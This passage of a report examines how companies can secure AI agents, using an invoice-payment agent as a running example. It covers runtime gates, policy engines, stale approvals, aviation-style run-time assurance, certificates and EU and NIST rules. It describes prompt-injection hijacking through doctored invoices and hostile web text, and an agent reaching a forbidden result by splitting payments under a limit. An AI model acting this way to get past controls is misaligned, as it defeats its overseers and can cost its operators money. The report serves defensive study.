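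Anthropic's example of the agent that worked out salaries is a harder case, because the agent had permission to read every document it used. Information-flow labels would limit the answer to people who could read all the sources, which would help if the agent was about to send the salaries to the whole company. The labels would not stop the agent from giving the salaries to a manager who could read them all but had never thought to combine the documents.

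The company could label the combination as confidential, but somebody would have to anticipate it. Anthropic argues that existing security definitions have no good category for such cases. NIST's definition of a security incident refers to acts "without lawful authority", and this agent arguably had authority for everything it did. The owner can use worst-case analysis to find out which documents the agent can read and where it can send text, but not to list everything a capable model might infer from those documents.

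### Does a restricted agent lose its value?

The main objection to tight limits is that people want agents for work they can't specify in advance. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent built for one workflow can have a narrow set of tools, while one meant to handle any request needs broader access. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, and they recommend building agents for particular applications instead.

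For payments, limiting the agent's tools sacrifices little. The company wants its invoice agent to read invoices in any layout and cope with odd wording, which it can still do if it can pay only approved payees. The company doesn't need it to invent new ways to move money. A clerk will have to approve suppliers' new bank accounts, but somebody should be doing that anyway.

Restrictions can even help an agent finish its work. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments and vote on simulated websites that contain hostile instructions. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 58.3% of the tasks on a copy of Reddit, while an unprotected agent completed 25.0%. Prudentia did better because the hostile text no longer diverted the planning model from the task. However, none of these tasks required the agent to act on what a stranger had written, so they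 suited Prudentia's design unusually well.

Anthropic replies that, for open-ended work, a tighter boundary around the agent allows more freedom inside it. A company could give a coding agent an unrestricted shell on a machine that has a copy of the code but no passwords, customer data or network connection. The agent could then run any command without asking permission, and the most damage it could do on the machine would be to ruin the copy. Its finished code would still need checking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked coding agent might add a reference to a malicious package, which a developer could then install.

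## Which checks have to be made while the agent runs?

The company can set the invoice agent's permissions in advance, but some of the company's rules depend on what has happened by the time the agent acts. To enforce a daily cap on payments, a program has to track how much the company has already paid that day. The company might also bar the agent from emailing strangers just after it has read suppliers' bank details. And if a clerk approves a supplier's new account in the morning but withdraws the approval at noon, payments to that account have to be blocked from then on.

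Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) that reading a database and sending an email can each be harmless alone but leak data when done one after the other. Noyan's fixed rules prevent such leaks by removing one of the two permissions, which also rules out some legitimate tasks. If the agent keeps both permissions, a check has to depend on what the agent has already done.

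### Rules that depend on the path

Kaptein and colleagues treat each rule as a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and tools. P is the path of steps completed so far in this run, and s\* is the action the agent proposes next. Σ is the state shared across the organisation, such as which approvals are in force and what other agents have read. The result is the probability that carrying out s\* would break the rule. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce every decision.

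Ordinary permissions are a special case of runtime checks that use only the agent's identity and the type of action. A prompt is not a runtime check, because nothing evaluates it before an action takes effect.

Kaptein and colleagues give eight example rules, and the company could check three of them before a task starts: that the agent matches its registered version, that its documentation is complete, and that the time is within permitted hours. Checking the time only at the start can miss a violation, though, because an agent that starts just before closing time may still be paying invoices afterwards. The other five rules depend on what happens during the run.

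For the invoice agent, one rule might be that after reading outside mail, it may pay a supplier only into an account that a clerk has approved, and only while that approval stands:

π = 1 if s\* is a payment, P includes outside mail, and Σ has no current approval of that account for that supplier

π = 0 otherwise.

On Thursday this could work as follows:

1. At nine, Σ lists the account ending in 3310 as approved for the paper supplier.
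2. The agent reads an invoice and proposes paying £4,200 into that account. The result is 0, so the payment goes ahead.
3. At ten, the supplier phones to say that criminals have taken over the account, and the clerk withdraws the approval.
4. At half past ten, another run reads a second invoice and proposes a payment to the same account. The result is 1, so the check blocks it.

Both runs have the same agent, tools and account number. The second run's path, P, doesn't record the phone call, so the check also needs Σ.

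Other rules give scores between 0 and 1. One divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data read so far by the maximum on the scale. If bank details are level 3 out of 4, any outside email sent after reading them scores 0.75. A program called a policy engine combines the scores of all the rules:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

Depending on v, the engine lets the action through, pauses the run to ask a person, or blocks the action and ends the task.

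This formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if the scores are real probabilities and the rules are independent. Ten rules that each score 0.1 give v = 0.65, even if the same harmless fact raised all ten scores. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that scores in current systems are often only a rough indication of severity, because too few labelled records exist to calibrate them. But they expect most useful rules, like the one about approved accounts, to be yes-or-no rules, which don't need calibrated scores. Their paper reports no experiments, and two of the researchers work at Kyvvu, which is developing a policy engine.

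### What a gate can enforce

A gate is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and allows or rejects each call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines one as a fixed function of the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, with no calls to a language model.

An ideal gate would stop every violation and never interfere with a compliant run. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a deterministic gate can do both for a rule if and only if the rule meets two conditions. First, every violation must happen at a definite point, so that a finite sequence of actions is enough to show that the rule has been broken, whatever happens later. Second, the gate must be able to recognise that point from the actions so far and the one proposed. The proof extends Hamlen and colleagues' work on monitors to irreversible actions.

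| Rule | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|
| No supplier receives more than £20,000 in a day | Yes, by keeping a total for each supplier |
| The agent sends nothing after the clerk revokes its access | Yes, by recording the revocation |
| No email containing personal data goes to an unapproved recipient | Only if the gate can reliably recognise personal data |
| The agent eventually confirms every payment | No |

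If the paper supplier has already received £17,000 today, another £4,200 would bring the total to £21,200, so the gate rejects the payment.

A gate cannot enforce the rule about confirmations because it cannot take back a payment if the confirmation never comes. Blocking the payment would interfere with a run that was going to send the confirmation. The company could instead require the agent to confirm each payment before making the next. A gate can enforce that rule, which would leave at most one payment per run unconfirmed.

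For personal data, the gate probably needs a language model to judge what an email means. The model can miss violations, and attackers can write text to mislead it. The theorem still applies, but only if the model's answers are correct.

### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can become invalid before the agent acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the claim now needs senior review.

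Their design separates the approval from an "allowance", which is the controller's permission to act on it. The controller records every fact the decision relied on, including the amount, the approver's authority and the version of each rule. If any of these changes, the allowance lapses permanently, even if the value changes back. The software that holds the payment credentials checks the allowance again immediately before paying, and the system must prevent any relevant change between that check and the payment.

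A gate that only checked the $5,000 limit at the time of payment would also catch the insurance example. The recorded history is more useful when the current facts look fine but differ from what the approver saw. Suppose the clerk approves a payment to the account ending in 3310, and somebody then changes the ledger to 8872. A check against the ledger would allow a payment to 8872, which the clerk never approved.

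Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 cases they wrote themselves, 27 of which contained a failure. Each case was a scripted series of facts, approvals and proposed actions, with no live model. They replayed the cases through their controller and a simpler one that checked each action only once.

In 15 cases, a later event invalidated an approval. The simpler controller missed all 15, while the new controller caught them all, holding 14 actions before they took effect and compensating for one that already had. Of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead given the final facts, 15 had an outside effect with the simpler controller and one did with the new controller.

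The new design also escalated 14 of the 43 proposed actions to people (32.6%), compared with five (11.6%). It unnecessarily held one of the 15 clean cases because the amount had changed, though the new amount was still within the approver's limit.

The controller needs a list of the relevant facts. In a separate set of five cases with many irrelevant events, a version that reacted to every change made 74 new decisions and cancelled five allowances unnecessarily. The version that tracked only the relevant facts did neither. But if the list omits a relevant fact, the controller may use an outdated approval.

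In the replay, the design worked as intended on cases written for it, which is fairly weak evidence that it would work in a real company. Bhadane and colleagues deliberately made the simpler controller unable to check again, and they acknowledge that a gate applying current rules at the moment of payment could detect many of the same changes. Two of the four researchers work at Runctrl, which sells this kind of product.

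### Testing the checker in advance

Aviation has a well-developed method for making sure a runtime check works before anyone relies on it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 whose student pilot passed out during a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

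Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for using AI agents in engineering, traces this architecture to a 2001 paper by Sha. Normally, a complex component that nobody has fully verified controls the system. In Auto GCAS this component is the pilot, but it can also be a neural network. A simpler monitor checks for danger and switches to a backup when necessary. Engineers concentrate their verification on the monitor, the switch and the backup.

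The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent the harm. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a wall. If the car is at distance d and can slow down at a rate a, it can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies

v² ≤ 2ad.

A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it is too late to brake. The monitor therefore calculates where each proposed action would lead. It allows the action if the car could still stop from there, and otherwise applies the brakes. If the engineers' model of the car is accurate, a car that starts in a safe state stays in one, whatever the complex component proposes.

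ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an aviation standard written mainly for drones, offers this approach, called run-time assurance, as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage. The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. Developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

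A gate for the invoice agent could be much simpler than a flight system. Testers can try it with a wrong account, a withdrawn approval, an amount exactly at the cap and two simultaneous payments, and they know what the gate should do in each case.

The rules also need checking, for example to find out whether a prohibition can ever take effect. Ray proves that no algorithm can always answer this question if rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, but that an algorithm can always answer it for a class of rules that includes payment caps and revoked access.

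In *NOMOS* (2026), a language model translates a written policy into rules for a gate. One model turned an airline policy into 10 rules, and a more advanced model turned it into 14. Task success did not differ significantly between the two sets, but someone would still need to check either set against the policy.

Testers should also run the gate and the agent together, because a refusal can change what the agent does next. In one of Ray's experiments, an agent did 389 tasks with and without a gate based on a small language model. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 tasks and only with it in five. Testers could not have found those five from recordings of the agent working without a gate.

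### When the model no longer matters

A proof about a gate, like a limit on tools, should still hold when the company replaces the model. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) give three conditions for this in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. The agent must have no way around the gate, the fallback must be safe, and the gate must decide which actions are allowed without relying on information from the model.

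An agent can try again after a gate blocks it, so even a low error rate for each proposal can let a harmful payment through. If a gate wrongly allows 5% of harmful payments and its errors are independent, the formula for repeated attacks gives a 40% chance that at least one of ten gets through, and a 92% chance for 50. An exact comparison with a list of approved accounts avoids this problem because it rejects an account that isn't on the list every time.

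For a run of T steps, Wan and colleagues prove that

chance of a violation ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

Here αₜ is an upper limit on the chance that the gate's set of allowed actions at step t includes an unsafe one, and η is the chance that the fallback or another part of the design fails. If there are 20 steps, αₜ is 1 in 10,000 at each step and η is 1 in 1,000, the total is at most 0.3%. The model doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit holds even if an attacker takes control of the model halfway through the run.

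A second theorem limits what any gate can do with the information it has. In the earlier case, a supplier and a thief send identical notices of a new bank account, so a gate that may accept at most 1% of the thief's notices can accept at most 1% of the supplier's. To do better, the company has to get more information, for example by phoning the supplier on a number it already had.

### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

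Agents that can run code may find a way around the gate, so the gate should hold the only credentials for the bank. That is a familiar engineering problem. Adapting methods like Simplex to systems controlled by language models is harder, and *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes this as an open question.

An F-16 has a recovery manoeuvre that pilots understand and engineers have tested. Refusing to pay is a similarly good fallback for the invoice agent, because a late payment usually costs little. But if an agent is halfway through moving a customer database, stopping it might leave both the old and new copies unusable. Someone would have to design a recovery procedure for each stage.

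An aircraft also approaches the ground gradually, which gives the monitor time to detect the danger, whereas a single tool call can make a payment irreversible. The gate therefore has to allow or block the call before it runs. Bhadane and colleagues warn that facts may still change after a valid payment leaves the company but before the bank completes it, and a check before the call can't catch that.

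Finally, a gate can only enforce rules that someone has written, and a bad business decision is much harder to define than a collision. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) similarly distinguishes safety systems that enforce precise limits on machines from its own checks on changes to cloud systems, which give only probabilistic assurance. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that an agent could learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable, such as two payments that are each under a limit.

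### What the runtime has to see

To certify a runtime, the software that decides what happens to each proposed action, engineers have to know that it will have enough information. The test in *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) requires that, for any set of situations the runtime cannot distinguish, at least one response is safe in all of them.

If the connection drops during a payment and the agent proposes trying again, the runtime needs to check the bank's records to see whether the first attempt succeeded. The agent should retry if it failed, but otherwise a retry would make the company pay twice. An acknowledgement that the bank received the request isn't enough, because it doesn't prove that the bank made the payment. If the runtime can't tell whether the payment was made, it can only wait or ask for help.

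The runtime may also need the agent's history. Zhong and Zhu prove that discarding it can make certification impossible, even if the runtime still allows for every action the agent might propose. Without the history, the runtime has to allow for every sequence of events that could have led to the present situation, and there may be no response that is safe for all of them.

Researchers tested a runtime in 450 episodes in which a model had to update records and could choose among servers. They then repeated the episodes with one resource removed at a time. The results cover the 428 episodes in which the model's proposals stayed within the range the proof assumed.

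| Runtime | Safety violations | Tasks completed | Tasks verified as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| Cannot see which server is in charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cannot always use the server it needs | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| Cannot verify the effect of an update | 0 | 410 | Not certifiable |

None of the four runtimes broke a safety rule, but the one that had no information about which server was in charge never finished a task. In the other 22 episodes, about 5%, the model made proposals outside the assumed range, so the certificate would not have covered those episodes.

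### Delay, false alarms and approval fatigue

Simple gates add little delay. *NOMOS* reports a delay of about three microseconds per decision, and customer-service simulations took 21.3 seconds on average with the gate and 20.1 without it. Using a language model as the checker required 347 extra model calls over 250 simulations.

The infrastructure around a gate can add more overhead. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe a system their company, Aurite AI, is piloting. Each agent in the system needs an additional identity process beside it, and every action has to wait for authorisation. If the checking service goes down, the agents stop working.

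The alternative is to let actions through when the check itself malfunctions. The gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* does this so that its own bugs don't block legitimate work. Auto GCAS also stays off if a system it depends on has failed, since a wrong manoeuvre could cause a crash. For payments, blocking is usually better, because the company can pay an hour later but may never recover money sent to a thief.

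False alarms can make a check useless even if it catches every violation. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers gave doing no harm and not interfering priority over preventing collisions. Pilots accepted the system partly because it rarely intervened without cause.

In Ray's experiments with agents running on small, now outdated models, one gate reduced successful attacks from 4.7% of runs to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of tool calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more permissive gate blocked 12% of calls and hardly affected task success, but the drop in successful attacks, to 3.2%, was not statistically significant.

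Sending doubtful cases to a person doesn't remove the problem. If a gate wrongly flags 2% of the company's 10,000 daily payments, the clerk gets 200 requests a day, which take nearly seven hours at two minutes each. If a real attack arrives once a month, the clerk will see about 6,000 false alarms for each attack, and may well be approving requests without reading them by the time it arrives.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new rules without enforcement to see how often the rules would intervene. They also recommend that the system ask for approval selectively and show the reviewer the relevant facts. For a changed bank account, the clerk needs to see the old and new account numbers, where the new one came from, and a phone number the company had for the supplier before the email arrived.

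## What can a certificate for an agent truthfully say?

Suppose the company has limited its payment tool to approved suppliers, put a gate between the agent and the bank, and finished its tests. Its auditor and insurer now want a document confirming that the agent is fit to make payments. An assessor can truthfully sign a certificate, but its scope must be much narrower than most people expect.

### What the assessor examines

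Certificates for AI can cover very different things, and a buyer may easily mistake one for another.

| What the assessor certifies | What the assessor examines | What could still go wrong with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| A management process | Whether the company has people and procedures for assessing AI risks and handling incidents | The company follows its procedure and approves a payment tool that accepts any account |
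| A model | How the model performs in a tester's harness | The company's own harness makes the model easier to fool |
| A configured agent | One version of the model, harness, prompts, tools and permissions together | Somebody changes one of these |
| A deployed service | The agent with its live accounts, data, staff and monitoring, over a stated period | Conditions change after the period ends |

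ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers an organisation's management processes. Certification bodies normally issue certificates to this standard for three years and audit the organisation every year. The auditors check that the organisation has suitable procedures and follows them, but they don't have to test how its agent responds to an attack such as a doctored invoice. A supplier with this certificate may well be more careful than one without it, but the buyer learns very little from it about any particular agent.

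A certificate for a model has a similar weakness. The *HarnessRisk* tests showed that a result from one harness could be badly wrong for another. For payments, the company needs a certificate for the configured agent, with conditions that connect it to the live service.

### Two statements about the invoice agent

With the restricted payment tool, an assessor might be able to defend this statement (the figures are invented):

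> While the conditions below hold, version 12 of the invoice agent can pay only bank accounts that a clerk has approved, whatever its model outputs. With 95% confidence, it pays the wrong supplier or amount in at most one in 10,000 runs on ordinary invoices.

| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | A fixed version of the model, harness and prompts, with automatic updates turned off |
| Tools | Read mail, look up suppliers, send a standard notice to a supplier's address on file, and pay approved suppliers up to £5 million a day in total |
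| Data | Invoices in English from existing suppliers, and bank details from the company's own ledger, which only a clerk can edit |
| Attacker assumed | Can send any email, even from a supplier's real address, and can control everything the model writes, but cannot log in to the company's systems |
| Evidence for the claim about accounts | Inspection of the payment tool, the gate and the bank permissions, and 500 forbidden requests, all of which the gate refused |
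| Evidence for the error rate | 30,000 runs on fresh invoices without a wrong payment |
| Attack test | 100 scenarios with 320 attempts at each. The attacker caused an early or duplicate payment to a genuine supplier in four scenarios, and a payment to an unapproved account in none |
| Expiry | 90 days after issue |
| Events that void both claims | A change to the payment tool, gate or bank permissions, a ledger edit by anyone except a clerk, or a payment to an unapproved account |
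| Events that void only the error rate | A change to the model, harness, prompts or another tool, the addition of a memory, or a rise above 5% in invoices of a kind that the tests left out |

The two claims rest on different evidence, so different changes void them. The claim about accounts depends on ordinary code and permissions, so it would still hold if the company replaced the model. The company would, however, have to repeat the trial runs before it could claim an error rate for the new model.

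Thieves could also get money without any breach of the certificate. If they took over a supplier's approved account, a payment to that account would still comply. The attack test is evidence of a remaining weakness, but we can't calculate a failure rate from it.

The company must be able to detect every event that voids the certificate. It can fix the model version and log each edit to the ledger, but it might miss a change to a hosted tool, so the certificate requires it to keep its own ledger.

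By contrast, the statement "this agent is safe" doesn't identify a version, so nobody can tell whether it still applies after an update. It doesn't specify a harm either, and an agent that never pays a thief could still email suppliers' bank details to one. No amount of testing could show that the statement is true, and after a loss the assessor could argue about what "safe" meant.

### The argument behind the certificate

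An assurance case is a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. For the claim about bank accounts, it could run as follows:

1. Only the gate holds credentials for the bank. The assessor establishes this by inspecting the permissions.
2. The gate and the payment tool accept account numbers only from the ledger. The assessor inspects their code and tests it with forbidden requests.
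3. Only a clerk can edit the ledger. The assessor checks this on the day of issue, and a log records every later edit.
4. These conditions still hold. Each evening, a program compares the bank statement with the approved accounts and alerts a manager to any difference or unexpected edit.

Trial runs add little to this argument, but they provide most of the evidence for the error rate. The payment cap limits the damage if that rate is wrong. Runtime records show how often the agent makes mistakes on real invoices, and the sooner staff find a series of wrong payments, the less the company stands to lose.

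Engineers who write assurance cases also look for "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail. One defeater for step 3 is that the firm hosting the ledger may let suppliers edit it. In the earlier example, the company lost money because it had never written down its assumption that only a clerk could make changes.

Researchers have worked on most parts of such an argument, but mostly separately. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern. Of these, 105 were about how agents behave and only 14 were about whether evidence stays valid over time. Benchmarks appeared in 97 of the papers on behaviour. Assurance cases appeared in none of them, but in 20 of the 35 papers on regulation. Only 54 of the 262 papers studied agents in a real environment. A single reviewer selected the papers. The counts measure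 how much researchers have published on each subject, which may differ from how well they understand it.

Mirto and colleagues identify a gap between monitoring an agent and deciding what to do about the results. A monitor might detect that the ledger tool has started returning an extra field, but someone must have decided beforehand whether such a change invalidates the earlier tests. They call for explicit conditions under which evidence expires. Age alone isn't enough, because a test from yesterday is out of date if the ledger's host changed the tool this morning.

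Another gap is between the records an agent produces and the evidence a reviewer needs. Regulators ask for traceable evidence and control over changes, but Mirto and colleagues find little guidance on how to turn trajectories, monitoring results and human overrides into evidence a reviewer can assess. The voiding events in the invoice certificate are one attempt to fill the first gap. However, the certificate's 90-day limit and 5% threshold are judgements that can't be derived from the rule of three.

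### The most ambitious case for certifying beforehand

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, want a signed certificate to determine whether an agent may be deployed. They argue that monitoring after deployment intervenes only once harm has occurred, and that human approval creates bottlenecks and depends on reviewers who may lack expertise. Their criticism of monitoring is fair when the monitoring only reads logs, but a runtime gate can block a payment before it happens.

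Test generation starts with an operating envelope, which lists the agent's permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, regulations and level of autonomy. A program then generates test scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules. For each regulation, the program creates at least one scenario in which the agent should apply it and one in which the agent should detect a violation. If a rule has a numerical threshold, such as the $10,000 limit above which American banks must report cash transactions, the program adds cases just above and below it. It also generates business calculations and attacks.

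A language model judges the agent's responses. Under the proposed rules, an agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios is approved, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's permission, and one below 80% cannot be deployed. The certificate contains the envelope, the scenarios, the results, the verdict, the date and a cryptographic signature. Any change to the agent's code, the model version or the ontology voids the certificate.

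Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent screened new customers without affecting real decisions. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. Their simulation then exposed the cause, a faulty rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Finding this fault before live use was worthwhile, and it did not require predicting the agent's every action.

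Their main experiment tested four methods of generating scenarios in five settings: financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. For each setting they compiled 25 regulatory requirements and planted five faults in an agent's instructions. Each method generated three sets of 30 scenarios per setting, making 1,800 scenarios in all.

| What the scenario generator received | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected when the scenarios ran |
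|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Types of user combined with types of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The structured ontology covered significantly more requirements than combining users with scenario types, which Tuan and Sanyal treat as the dominant existing method. Its lead over the other two methods could have been due to chance. On average, a set of 30 scenarios left about 13 of the 25 requirements untested. Coverage might be higher in normal use, because Tuan and Sanyal hid 30% of the regulatory rules from the generator to test whether it was merely repeating them.

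The ontology's scenarios also detected the fewest faults. This may be due to Claude Sonnet 4, the old model that generated them, because detection rose to 51% when Gemma generated the scenarios and 56% when Qwen did. An assessor relying on any of these sets would still have missed a large share of the planted faults.

The proposal requires tests to cover 95% of the applicable regulations, and the experiment reached about half of that. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark either. The isolated test runner and the mechanism for blocking deployment are still designs. Claude Sonnet 4 also served as the judge, and Tuan, who founded the company developing the platform, designed both the ontology and the checklist used to measure coverage. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge these problems and want outside experts and other models to check the results.

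Even with a better generator, the certificate could approve an agent that fails every scenario of one kind, because the verdict depends on the overall score. Suppose 100 scenarios include five with doctored invoices, and the agent pays the thief in all five but passes the other 95. It scores 95% and is approved. A stricter rule could require the agent to pass every scenario that involves an irreversible payment.

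The conditions for voiding the certificate are also too narrow, because they cover only changes to the agent's code, model and ontology. If the firm hosting the ledger began letting suppliers edit their bank details, thieves could redirect the agent's payments to themselves while the signature remained valid.

Separate certificates for two agents don't by themselves show that the agents are secure together, either. Suppose an assessor certifies the invoice agent on the assumption that only a clerk edits the ledger, and the company later buys a certified purchasing agent that adds new suppliers to the ledger. Each agent may behave as its certificate describes, but together they can add a fraudulent supplier and pay it. Tuan and Sanyal leave this problem to future work and present their certificate as a complement to runtime controls.

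### What the European rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to carry out a conformity assessment before sale or use. The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that selects job applicants is. Providers of hiring systems normally do the assessment themselves, so a completed assessment doesn't necessarily mean that an outsider has examined the agent.

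The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer could therefore keep using an older hiring agent without a new assessment, and might have a reason to put off improving it.

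One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. The finished standard covers quality management, so it mainly concerns how a provider runs its organisation.

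*Article 43*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires a new assessment if an assessed system undergoes a "substantial modification". Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, this includes a change in the system's purpose or a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture. If a system continues to learn in use, the resulting changes are exempt if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the first assessment.

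It is unclear how this applies to agents. An agent that saves notes about applicants might count as continuing to learn. Replacing its model looks more like a modification, but the provider would have to decide whether the new model could affect compliance, since even a model that does better on most tests might be easier to misuse.

Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform throughout their time in use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for these plans. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, notes that the guidance replaces a planned mandatory template, but that providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan. A provider could learn from this data that its agent had rejected applicants unfairly, but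 the monitoring duty doesn't itself require a check before each rejection.

Outside assessors evaluate some high-risk systems, and they must apply for approval to assess particular types of AI. The new regulation lists agentic AI under "other emerging AI technologies", with a different code from generative AI, so an assessor approved only for generative AI would seem to need further approval to assess agents.

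### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has another way to deal with updates. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA has finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices, while its wider guidance on managing such devices over their lifetime is still a draft.

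The invoice company could agree with its assessor on a similar plan for replacing the model. The new version would need to complete 30,000 clean runs on fresh invoices and resist a current attacker at least as well as the old one. The company would then use it on a small share of invoices for a week and return to the old version if errors rose. This would be much more practical than repeating the certification whenever the developer releases a model.

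But the plan can cover only changes that the company foresees and controls, so it doesn't help when an outside firm changes a tool without notice or a thief invents a better attack. A plan that permitted "any improvement to the model" would also be too vague, because the assessor would have nothing definite to test.

### How the schemes compare

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer to certifying a configured agent than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It combines an audit of the vendor's safeguards with technical tests of the agent, and the vendor must repeat the tests while the certificate is valid. Repeated tests can show that a new attack works, but an attacker could use it before the next round of tests.

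NIST has been working on control overlays, which adapt a general list of security controls to a particular kind of system but are not certificates. Its main catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, already covers access, logging and monitoring, and in August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. Tuan and Sanyal also mention NIST's Agent Standards Initiative of February 2026, which covers agents' identity, security and ability to work together.

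| Scheme | What somebody examines | How often | Whether it covers behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's procedures | Every year, with a three-year certificate | Only through the organisation's own monitoring |
| AIUC-1 | The vendor's safeguards and the agent's test results | Repeatedly while the certificate lasts | Through repeated tests, without checking each live action |
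| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk system and its documents | Before sale or use, and after a substantial modification | No |
| EU monitoring under Article 72 | Data on a high-risk system's performance | Throughout its life | Yes, mostly after the event |
| NIST overlays | The security controls around a system | As often as the organisation's own rules require | Yes, if the organisation selects and applies monitoring controls |
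| FDA change plans | Planned changes and the tests for each | When the manufacturer applies, with tests at each change | No, but other FDA rules require reports of problems |

None of these schemes alone would support the statement about the invoice agent. The company could use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise the work and an overlay to choose controls, but somebody would still have to inspect the payment tool and run the trials.

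### New rules for agents, or additions to the old ones?

NIST received over 80 substantive replies when it asked how to secure agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review for the Technology Policy Institute, found that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and many trade associations were among those who wanted agent-specific additions to documents such as SP 800-53 and opposed a parallel system. NIST's own review, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that basic security principles still apply but need adapting.

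The argument for extending existing controls to agents is mainly practical. Companies already have staff and auditors who understand them, and least privilege is as useful for an agent as for an employee's account. A separate framework would duplicate many of these controls, and a company might satisfy one set of rules while neglecting the other.

The same replies contain the best argument for rules specific to agents. Respondents generally described agents as a different category from ordinary software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning, memory and delegated authority, and can take many steps very quickly. Microsoft agreed with Anthropic that existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Many respondents also wanted agents to have their own verifiable identities, with permissions that an administrator can revoke immediately.

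The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems, since most supporters of extension want new controls for agents inside the old documents. Whose design the standard adopts matters more. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that several companies are promoting their own approaches to agent identity, and that the winner would gain a lasting advantage. They also expect a voluntary NIST standard to become hard to avoid once courts, insurers and government buyers rely on it. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned that rules written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones.

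Whichever approach NIST chooses, it will have to ask for monitoring that the field doesn't yet know how to do well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for NIST. It found that good practice, validated methods and even common terms were still at an early stage. Who should monitor a system, and how often, remained open questions.

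The wording of a control may matter more than which document contains it. An auditor using a general control could ask whether the invoice agent has only the access it needs, and the company could honestly answer that the agent needs to make payments. If the control were written for agents, the auditor could ask whether the model can choose which account receives the money.

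## What should a buyer ask for before and after purchase?

If the company buys its invoice agent instead of building one, the vendor will probably supply a report of its own tests. The vendor ran those tests with its own mailbox, ledger and pretend bank. The buyer supplies the real ones, and so decides who can email the agent, who can edit the ledger and how much the bank lets the agent pay. The buyer could therefore lose money even if the vendor's report is entirely accurate, for example by letting suppliers edit their own bank details.

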